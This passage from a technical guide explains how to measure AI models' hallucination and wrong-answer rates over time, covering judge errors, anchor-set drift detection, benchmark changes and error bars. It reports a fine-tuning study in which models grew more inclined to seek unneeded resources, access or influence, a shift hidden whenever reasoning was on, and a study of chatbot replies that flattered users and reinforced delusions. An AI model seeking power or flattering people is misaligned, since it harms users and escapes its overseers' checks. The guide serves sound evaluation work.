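The uncorrected row has a margin of only 2.8 points, but its interval is centered on the wrong number. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

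Feng and colleagues examine whether a team can conclude that the true failure rate is below a limit. They first convert the limit to the rate expected in the judge's labels. For Judge A, a true rate of 30% would appear as 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30, or 30.5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 30%, the team needs a reported rate below 28.1% if it knows the judge's error rates exactly, or below 26.7% if it has estimated them from 100 wrong answers and 100 others. November's 28.0% would pass with known error rates but fails with estimated ones, only because the labelled sample is small.

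A team that has to pay for human labels anyway can still get a more precise estimate by using the judge. Labelling 200 random answers by hand and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 6.2 points, while using the same 200 labels to correct Judge A's rate would give about 5.1. The gain is modest for a single month, but the team can reuse the estimated error rates in later months as long as they stay the same.

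The judge has to be much more accurate to be worth using when failures are rare than when they are common. The table applies Lee and colleagues' condition to a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, assuming unlimited judge labels and many human labels.

| True failure rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed to beat hand-labelling |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 27% | 87% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

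None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

The uncertainty matters less for changes than for levels. If the judge makes the same errors in both months, the true change is the reported change divided by *J*. The 3-point rise becomes 3.5 points with a *J* of 0.85, and stays between 3.3 and 3.8 for any *J* from 0.80 to 0.90. A scorecard team can therefore use a roughly calibrated judge to track changes, provided its errors stay the same.

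### When the errors depend on the model

Even if the judge stays the same, it may make different errors when the assistant changes. Suppose the wrong answers from November's version are more plausible, and Judge A catches 80% of them instead of 90%. Judge A would then report that 25.3% of answers were wrong, almost the same as in October, although the true share had risen by 3.5 percentage points.

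Fiedler shows how this can distort a comparison of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the shared correction was wrong for at least one of them, and dividing by a small *J* magnified the error.

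Those are very weak judges, and a judge that compares short replies with a reference answer should do much better. But the same problem appeared in a milder form on the mathematics questions, with fewer warning signs. The two models were practically tied and the judge's *J* did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Near-ties are normal for a monthly scorecard, which usually compares two similar versions of one assistant.

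The remedy is to label some of the new model's own answers. Fiedler got the most reliable results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 26% of a random sample of November's answers wrong. The judge flagged 27% of that sample and 28% of all 1,000 answers. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 26 + (28 − 27) = 27%. The method chooses a smaller λ for a weaker judge, so with a useless judge it uses only the human labels. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

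The PPI++ estimate is biased if the labelled sample has a different share of right answers from the full set, which can happen when October's labels are reused in November. Lee and colleagues show this for a closely related method. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works despite that difference, but it requires the judge's error rates to stay constant. A practical compromise is to use the formula in ordinary months and label a fresh sample whenever the assistant's model or system prompt changes.

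### One model at 0.8% and 12.5%

Different judges can produce very different hallucination rates for the same model. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed a rate of 0.8% for o3-mini-high, based on HHEM's labels for summaries of 831 short documents. Tamber and colleagues, several of them Vectara researchers, used FaithJudge and reported 12.52% for the same model across four sets of material combined.

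| Material | Responses flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, FaithBench | 25 of 72 | 34.7% |
| Summaries, RAGTruth | 12 of 150 | 8.0% |
| Answers to questions, RAGTruth | 9 of 139 | 6.5% |
| Business overviews written from data, RAGTruth | 18 of 150 | 12.0% |

The choice of test material accounts for part of the gap. FaithBench consists of articles from Vectara's leaderboard on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. For RAGTruth, Tamber and colleagues kept only sources for which people had found a hallucination in at least one model's response. They also counted invalid responses as hallucinations, such as those that failed to summarise the article meaningfully. The rate for summaries alone is even higher, at 16.7%, so the extra tasks are not the main reason for the gap.

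Harder material can't explain the whole sixteenfold gap, though. HHEM's 0.8% is about 7 of 831 summaries, whereas FaithJudge flagged 25 summaries in a set of just 72 articles from the same leaderboard. Some of the 25 are probably false alarms, since FaithJudge flagged 13% of the FaithBench summaries that people had found consistent. Correcting for its errors leaves about 23. Even if the summaries of all the other documents had no errors, 23 in 831 would be a rate of 2.8%, more than three times HHEM's figure. This estimate is rough because o3-mini-high may have written different summaries for the two tests, but it suggests that the choice of judge accounts for at least a factor of three in the gap. The rest could come from either the judge or the material.

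HHEM probably missed many errors. Its open version had a balanced accuracy of 52.6% on whole summaries in FaithBench, or a *J* of only 0.05. This test is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because its disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles went into FaithBench. On the three other sets of summaries, its balanced accuracy was between 64% and 77%.

FaithJudge also applies a strict standard. On their poster, Tamber and colleagues show a summary that calls a chemical "carcinogenic" where the article has "reportedly carcinogenic", and FaithJudge counted the omission as a hallucination. A company has to decide whether it agrees with that standard before it chooses a judge.

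### Stable rankings and stable levels

Tamber and colleagues also had three models judge one another on the same tasks, so the material did not differ. The table shows how many of 511 responses each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 (10.2%) | 31 (6.1%) | 71 (13.9%) |
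| o3-mini-high | 64 (12.5%) | 29 (5.7%) | 94 (18.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 (20.5%) | 72 (14.1%) | 110 (21.5%) |

The rate for o3-mini-high ranges from 5.7% to 18.4%, depending on the judge. Its rank hardly changes: it is second with two judges and narrowly first with the third. With a 10% target, the choice of judge would determine whether it gets a green or red flag, but a buyer choosing among the three models would reach nearly the same conclusion with any of the judges.

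Sheahan and Carroll found similar stability on a larger scale when they ranked 15 models by their replies to public WildChat conversations. The rankings from a GPT-5-based judge and an o3-based judge had a correlation of 0.971. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, and models moved by about half a position on average. But both judges were based on OpenAI models, so they may share a bias. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, and comparing it with a second judge that had the same preference would not reveal this.

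Rankings tend to stay the same despite a judge's errors because the reported rate is (1 − specificity) + *J* × true rate. If the judge has the same error rates on every model and *J* is above zero, a model with a higher true rate also gets a higher reported rate. The reported rates themselves depend on both error rates, so they change with every judge. The order can still change if the judge is weak or is less accurate on some models than others. Among the ten models in FaithBench, HHEM's leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs differently from human labels, and FaithJudge did so for 6.

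A high rank correlation between an old judge and its replacement does not justify continuing the series as if the judge had not changed. A scorecard compares scores with a target and a limit, and a new judge can shift those scores without changing their order. It also compares an assistant with a slightly different version of itself, and such close pairs are the most likely to change order.

### The anchor-set method

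A silent update to the judge by its provider is harder to notice than a replacement the team makes itself, because a worse score could come from the assistant or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes telling them apart with an anchor set, a fixed collection of the assistant's past answers with fixed human labels. Because these answers don't change, the judge must have changed if their scores shift.

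The method monitors a product continuously and has five steps.

1. **Label the anchors.** Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 answers that people have scored and never changes them.
2. **Record the baseline.** The judge scores every anchor, and the team calculates the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. **Test the product.** A cheap judge scores every new answer and the main judge scores 30% of them. A running test looks for a fall in quality.
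4. **Test the judge.** After every five new answers, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A second running test looks for a shift in the gap, in either direction.
5. **Reach a verdict.** If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If only the product test does, the verdict is "system". If the anchor test does, the verdict is "judge", unless its alarm comes too long after the product alarm.

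The delay allowed in step 5 is called the guard window. It is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product test before the anchor test. With a window of 300 answers, an anchor alarm up to 300 answers after the product alarm still changes the verdict to "judge".

Both tests must stay valid even though someone checks them after every answer, so Li uses a betting scheme. A notional stake starts at 1. Before each new anchor score, Li bets that the gap has shifted in one direction, using only earlier scores to set the size of the bet, λ. The stake is then multiplied by 1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap). A second stake is used to bet on a shift in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, neither stake tends to grow, and the chance that a given stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In one experiment, Li runs ten stakes, one for each direction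 on each of five rating scales, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10% however long the monitoring lasts.

Li tried the method on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 assistant replies, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, the judge silently switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs, typically about 500 replies after the change. On a second dataset of summaries, it was "judge" in 50 of 60 runs, and the other 10 ended with no alarm. The verdict was never "product", but this proves little because the product test checks only for falling scores, which a switch to a higher-scoring judge can't cause.

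The harder experiment gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores and so could make the product look worse. With a guard window of 300, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs and "system" in the other 10. With a window of 50, the verdict was "system" 29 times. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, every run with a window of 300 reached the correct verdict of "judge".

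In half of those 120 runs, the assistant had also become worse, and the method still counts "judge" as the right verdict. This is reasonable, because nobody can trust an alarm about the assistant from a judge that has changed. But a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the assistant, so the team still has to check the assistant with a judge it trusts.

Li compared the anchor test with a method described as standard industry practice, a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score at the 5% level. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor test. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent checks would produce at least one 75% of the time. The z-test also seemed faster at detecting real changes, but 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change happened.

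The number of anchors and the rate of rescoring strongly affect detection. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 replies, the method caught the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs. The product test was less reliable than the anchor test. When only the product had become worse, the product test identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant replies and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

Li tested only two real changes of judge and simulated the product's decline. The method pools all topics, so it might miss a change in the judge that affects only medical questions. The human labels can also go out of date, for example when a company changes its refund policy. And the anchors can't reveal the problem Fiedler describes, where the same judge handles a new model's answers less well. Unchanged results on the anchors therefore show that the judge is the same but don't establish that it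 is still accurate.

### A monthly version for a small team

A team that reports once a month can rescore the whole anchor set just before it grades the month's answers, so it doesn't need continuous testing. At the price Li assumes for the main judge, $0.00156 per call, rescoring 200 anchors costs about 31 cents. Labelling them takes more effort, nearly seven hours for one person at two minutes per answer, but most of that work is done only once.

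For the wrong-answer share, the team could choose 100 wrong answers and 100 others, including some borderline cases. On the first day it should run the judge over the set twice, because many judges label a few answers differently each time. The number of labels that change between the two runs shows how much variation is normal.

Each month, the team records how many of the 100 wrong anchors the judge flags and how many of the other 100. It needs both figures because overall agreement can stay the same when the judge changes. Suppose Judge A flags 90 of the wrong anchors and 5 of the others, while Judge B flags 95 and 10. Both label 185 of the 200 correctly, but switching from A to B adds 5 points to the scorecard row.

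| Anchor labels | Scorecard row | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal variation | No clear change | None |
| Normal variation | Clear change | System |
| More than normal variation | Any result | Judge |

A more lenient judge can hide a decline in the assistant, so the last verdict applies even when the row looks steady. The team should then grade last month's answers with the new judge before it reports any change, which requires having saved those answers. It should also relabel a sample of current answers, since the old judge's error rates no longer apply.

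Monthly checks also produce false alarms, though far fewer than checks after every answer. With twelve checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% at the 5% significance level and about 11% at the 1% level. A false alarm does little harm here, because the team can run the anchors again.

The team can easily prevent or find some judge changes without statistics by choosing a dated snapshot of the judge and recording its name, prompt, settings and cut-off next to each month's result. The team can then use the anchors to check for changes that nobody recorded. The anchors must stay out of the judge's prompt, because there they would show the judge how to label them. When the company's standards change, people should relabel the affected anchors, and the team should record a new baseline with the current judge.

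## Keeping months comparable when the test, settings or model version changes

A scorecard value depends on the test, settings and model version as well as the judge. These eventually change because tests become too easy, teams adjust settings to save money, and providers retire models. A team can still compare months if it knows what changed and has measured at least one month under both the old and new conditions.

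### The measurement log

The team should store a log entry with every value on the scorecard.

| Item | What to record | A change that could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Test version and list of question numbers | Harder questions replace outdated ones |
| Prompt template | All the text around each question | A new line says that admitting ignorance is acceptable |
| Grading prompt | Full text, with the judge's snapshot and cut-off | Partly right answers start to count as right |
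| Model version | Dated snapshot, provider, and whether the test used the app or the API (the interface for software) | The provider points the same name at a new model |
| System prompt | Full text or version number | A new line asks for brief answers |
| Tools and retrieval | Tools switched on, date of the document collection | The assistant gains web search |
| Temperature | The setting for how randomly the model picks its words | A higher value makes unlikely answers more common |
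| Reasoning effort | Setting, length limit, treatment of unfinished answers | The product moves from high to low effort |
| Number of runs | Answers per question and how the team combines them | A majority vote replaces an average |

The questions, prompt template, grading prompt and number of runs belong to the test, and the team should keep them fixed for as long as it can. The other items belong to the product, so the test should use whatever customers currently get, even when that changes. If a new system prompt raises the wrong-answer share, the assistant has become worse and the scorecard should show it. The log helps the team find the cause.

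Changing the number of runs per question can shift a score, depending on how the team combines the results. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If the team asks it five times and averages the results, the expected score is still 60%, with less noise. If the team counts the question as right when at least three of the five answers are right, the expected score rises to 68%.

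### Lower scores from the same answers

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. It had removed saturated questions, which nearly every model answers correctly, so most models scored lower. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to "the dataset change, not model regression" and plots each model's net score on both versions.

The running example shows why such a fall is automatic. Suppose the assistant got 265 easy questions right in October, and the company then drops them from its fixed test set. The table shows October's results with and without those questions.

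| October's answers | All 1,000 questions | Remaining 735 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Wrong-answer share | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| Guess rate | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Net score | 35 | 12 |

The guess rate stays the same because its formula already leaves out right answers. It would change if the assistant had missed some of the dropped questions, but usually by less than the other scores. Dropping easy questions also makes changes easier to see, because questions the assistant always gets right dilute any change in the rest.

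### Vectara's new articles

Vectara made a much larger change to its hallucination leaderboard in November 2025. The leaderboard had used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and the best models' hallucination rates were all so close to zero that it no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then retested many of the same models. The older rates below come from Vectara's table of 12 August 2025.

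| Model | Old documents | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal effort | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (version 0528) | Above 10% |

TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5. A reader who compared that with the November figure could conclude that GPT-5 had become more than seven times as unreliable in three months.

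Harder material probably explains much of the rise. Vectara found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally on longer articles too. But the prompt also changed, and now tells models not to infer anything and to keep summaries within 20% of the original's length. The old rates covered only the 831 documents that every model had summarised, while each model's new rate covers every article it summarised. The judge also changed from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, possibly at the same time. The published rates don't show how much each change contributed.

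Incomplete labels also make results hard to compare. Vectara's announcement doesn't give GPT-5's effort setting or the version of DeepSeek-R1. If Vectara tested the original R1, its rate may even have fallen.

### Repairing a break

A series break is much easier to repair if the team plans for it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Before the switch, the team saves the old questions, prompts and judge settings.
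2. It runs the old and new versions of the test on the same model, with the same settings, in the same month.
3. It marks the break on the chart and puts the test version next to every value.
4. It fills in the previous value from the new version, and calculates changes only between values from one version.

Suppose the company runs both versions in October and reports only the shorter test starting in November. In November, 15 of the assistant's 280 wrong answers are on the dropped questions, so the other 265 are on the remaining 735.

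| Comparison | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test in both months | 34% | 36% | +2 points |
| Old test, then new test | 25% | 36% | +11 points |

The scorecard should report the 2-point rise, because 9 of the 11 points come from the switch. The company also has to reconsider its target of 25% and limit of 30%, which it chose for the old test. October's unchanged answers would already exceed that limit on the new test.

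The full set of 1,000 questions showed a rise of 3 points, slightly more than the shorter set. If the company chose the 265 questions because the assistant got them right in October, some of those right answers were probably lucky. Errors on these questions could only increase in November, so leaving them out hides part of the decline. Using earlier months' results or other models' answers to choose which questions to drop is safer.

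A team that forgot to run both versions may still be able to get a comparable value for October. If the new test is a shorter version of the old one, the team can recalculate October's value from saved labels. If the questions are new, it can run them on October's snapshot, provided the snapshot is still available. Otherwise it should leave the previous value blank. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* follows this rule in a gallery of language models. A model without a score on version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gets "N/A", even if it had one on version 4.3.2, and the older scores stay in separate fields.

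Version numbers should cover small changes as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists tests in the index by version, including AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the index's judges that August in what it called a minor update, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same. If the questions and the judge have to change in the same month, the team can separate the two effects by grading both sets of answers with both judges. This takes little extra work because the answers already exist.

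### When linking two series is defensible

Managers often want one unbroken line on the chart. To draw it, the team can convert the old values to the new scale by adding the gap from the overlap month (9 points in the example) or multiplying by the ratio (1.36). Both methods turn October's 25% into 34%, but they give different results for other months. If the old test's June result was 15%, adding the gap makes it 24% and multiplying makes it about 20%.

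The ratio is the better choice when the company has only dropped questions that the assistant always gets right, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the total shrinks. Even so, the ratio would convert November's 28% on the old test to 38%, whereas the actual result on the new test was 36%. That 2-point error is as large as the change the scorecard is meant to report.

If the two tests share no questions, the gap is also uncertain because of sampling. With 1,000 questions in each test and rates of 25% and 34%, the gap is 9 points with a 95% margin of about 4, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 13 points. Every converted value has the same added uncertainty.

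Linking is defensible if the new test uses the same kind of question and the same formula, and if the team has run both tests on several versions of the assistant and found a similar gap or ratio each time. The linked line can then show a long-term trend, with the converted values drawn in a different style. The team shouldn't use it to decide whether this month's row is amber or red.

No single gap or ratio could convert all of these models' hallucination rates from Vectara's old series to its new one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose by 0.4 points, while Grok 4's rose by more than 5. GPT-5 at high effort had a lower rate than Flash-Lite on the old documents, but at least three times Flash-Lite's rate on the new articles.

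Keeping some questions unchanged from one version of the test to the next makes later breaks in the monthly scores easier to interpret. If the score on 200 shared questions holds steady while the overall score jumps, the new questions probably caused the jump.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Teams usually know when they have replaced their questions, but they may not think of a cheaper reasoning setting as a new test condition. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how much that setting can hide. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Some versions of the training data contained only correct advice, while others included some subtly harmful answers.

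Kaplan then tested whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that it didn't need for its task, and counted turning them down as the aligned answer. The test had 30 questions, each worded six ways. The model also answered 240 new medical questions. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers differed from that of the version trained only on correct advice, and what share of the medical answers were harmful.

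| Harmful share of training data | Aligned answers, reasoning on | Aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

When three quarters of its training advice was harmful, the model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, about 57% of its answers were aligned, compared with 88% for the version trained on correct advice. In a separate experiment, the gap for this model shrank from 21 points without reasoning to 5 points after only 256 tokens of reasoning, although most of that reasoning was unfinished.

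It isn't clear why this happens. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan tested only two small models, and just one of them, Qwen, could reason. The experiments didn't measure factual recall or whether the models gave in to pushback, so we don't know how much the effect would change a truthfulness scorecard.

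Reasoning effort can affect hallucination rates. In Vectara's August table, GPT-5's rate was more than three times as high at minimal effort as at high effort. But more effort doesn't always lower the rate. For o4-mini, it was 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default and 5.1% at high.

A scorecard should therefore have a separate row for each reasoning setting that a large share of customers gets. The team should also test every new model version with reasoning off, if the model allows it, even if the product normally uses reasoning. Otherwise a fault introduced by retraining in July might appear only in November, when someone lowers the reasoning effort to save money. The team would then blame the new setting, and would have to test older versions at that setting to find when the fault began.

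The log should also record how unfinished answers are handled, for the same reason. When a model in Kaplan's main experiments reached its length limit without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. The original Qwen almost never reached the limit, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts. Kaplan's later experiment suggests that discarding these attempts hid part of the change, because the change seemed greater in the longest reasoning.

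A company that hosts its own model should also record which server ran the test. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the rise shown in the company's November row.

### One model name, two months apart

A team can keep every setting fixed and still test a different model, because providers can change which model many API names refer to. According to OpenAI's documentation, for example, gpt-5-chat-latest refers to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests run under that name, in mid-August and early October 2025.

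Both tests used the same 14 opening messages, about conspiracy theories, manic episodes and similar subjects. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, while helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar ratio in October.

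A change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal, because chatgpt-4o-latest scored roughly the same in both rounds. Kirgis and colleagues don't identify the cause. OpenAI's mental health update of 3 October is an obvious candidate if the second round came after it. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Human graders also scored the October conversations, but not the August ones, and they rated helpful behaviour only about 2.6 times as high as harmful behaviour.

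The study also shows why the log should record whether a test used the app or the API. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour per turn through the API, compared with 7.4 in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API (2.0) than in the app (2.3). A team that switched its GPT-4o test from one to the other would have recorded a large change, even though the model itself might not have changed.

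If the provider offers no dated snapshot of the model, the team should log the exact date of every test and check the provider's release notes before explaining a change in scores.

### Tracking token probabilities between reports

A monthly test can't show on which day a model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check cheap enough to run every hour. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could use. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the answer. These log probabilities shift when almost anything in the model changes, even if the visible answer stays the same.

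The check sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider's servers process other requests at the same time and may use different hardware. The method therefore compares averages over two periods:

*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

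If three candidates average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before, and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 after, then *S* is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.2. To check whether that could be chance, the method repeatedly shuffles all the measurements into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much.

In laboratory tests on five open models, the method could detect a change as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model less. One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

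Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues mention contacting four providers about earlier cases, of which two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The count may well be too low, because the field version ignored any shift with *S* below 1.0, the level at which probabilities typically change by a factor of about 2.7.

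An alarm shows that something changed but not what, since new hardware and a retrained model can both set it off. *S* also doesn't measure whether answers became more truthful or more sycophantic. After an alarm, the team should run its fixed test set early and note the date in the log. The model can also change without setting off an alarm, because the check covers only the first token of one reply. A request sent straight to the provider bypasses the company's own system prompt and documents, so the check can't detect changes to them.

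Availability is the main practical limit. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. Providers can also block such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring a minimum of 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

A team without log probabilities can repeat a small set of multiple-choice questions instead. When Chauvin and colleagues did this with 100 algebra questions, it separated changed models from unchanged ones almost as well overall as log probabilities did, though it missed more of the smallest changes. Running the questions every hour would cost $332 a year, and running them once a day about $14. The test compared ten runs with ten others, so a daily schedule would need about ten days after a change to match it, which is soon enough for a monthly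 report.

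## Deciding whether a month's change is real

The rise in the share of wrong answers from 25% to 28% might not mean that the assistant became worse, even if the test, settings and judge stayed the same. An unchanged assistant scores slightly differently each time it is tested, so the team needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Sources of noise

The choice of questions is one source of noise, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have been slightly easier or harder. The model's randomness is another. An assistant with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right in some months and wrong in others. The judge also adds noise, since it may label the same borderline answer wrong one day and right the next.

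Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model fully repeatable. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero. The number of distinct replies was still 24% of total runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, although this includes harmless changes of wording. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering the temperature can turn a model's randomness into fixed differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average out.

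Estimates of the judge's contribution vary widely because researchers have measured different things. Kaplan had one judge label 600 replies twice, and the two labels matched 98.5% of the time. In his comparisons between models, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared three judges on 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% too small in the safety test and a test of political ideology.

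The choice of judge introduces error that adding questions does not reduce, but using the same judge every month removes most of it from comparisons between months.

The computing set-up can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on one coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. The error bars below don't include such differences, so the team has to keep the set-up fixed.

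### Error bars for a change

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.37 points for October and 1.42 for November. If the two months had used different questions, the standard error of the change would be

√(1.37² + 1.42²) = 1.97 points

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.9 to +6.9 points. It includes zero, so on this analysis the rise could easily be due to chance.

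But the assistant answered the same questions both times, so the team can compare the labels question by question. Suppose the labels divide as follows, with refusals counted as not wrong.

| | Not wrong in November | Wrong in November |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong in October | 670 | 80 |
| Wrong in October | 50 | 200 |

If *b* questions are newly wrong and *c* are no longer wrong, the standard error of the paired difference is

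√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 80 and *c* = 50, the standard error is 1.14 points and the 95% interval is +0.8 to +5.2, which no longer includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because a question that is hard in October is usually hard in November too, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra answers.

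McNemar's test (1947) gives the same result using the 130 questions whose label changed. If the assistant were no better or worse than before, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 50 would be about 1.1%. This probability is the *p*-value, and a result is significant at the 5% level if its *p*-value is below 5%.

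As a quick check, a team can compare *b* − *c* with 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*). In the example, 30 is more than 22.3, so the rise is significant. If 165 questions had become wrong and 135 had stopped being wrong, the rise would still be 3 points, but the threshold would be 33.9, so it would not be significant. A team that saves only the monthly totals can't tell these cases apart.

The calculation assumes that the judge is accurate and hasn't changed. If the judge has Judge A's error rates in both months, the corrected rise of 3.5 points has an interval of 0.9 to 6.1 points. If the judge changed between the months, this interval is invalid.

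These intervals also treat the 1,000 questions as a sample of everything people might ask. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that only the model's randomness matters if people care only about the exact questions tested, as with a driving test whose questions are public. A company usually cares about questions its customers haven't asked yet, so it should use the wider interval, which also accounts for the sampling of questions.

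### Related questions

The formulas so far assume independent questions. If the company wrote four questions about each of 250 help pages, a model that misreads one page may get all four wrong. The test then contains less information than 1,000 independent questions would, and error bars from these formulas are too narrow.

To correct for this, the team treats each group of related questions as one cluster. For every question, it takes the change in the label (+1 if newly wrong, −1 if no longer wrong, otherwise 0) and subtracts the average change across all questions. It adds the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions.

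If the changes within each group of four have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large. The interval for the 3-point rise then widens to between −0.1 and +6.1, which includes zero, so the rise is no longer significant.

Miller measured the size of this effect on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies this much, a team has to calculate it for its own questions.

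*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas to more than two models, which would suit a team comparing several months at once. Its mixed-effects model estimates one typical correlation for all clusters of questions. Miller's method is safer when some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't, because it uses the variation in each cluster directly.

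### The smallest change a test can detect

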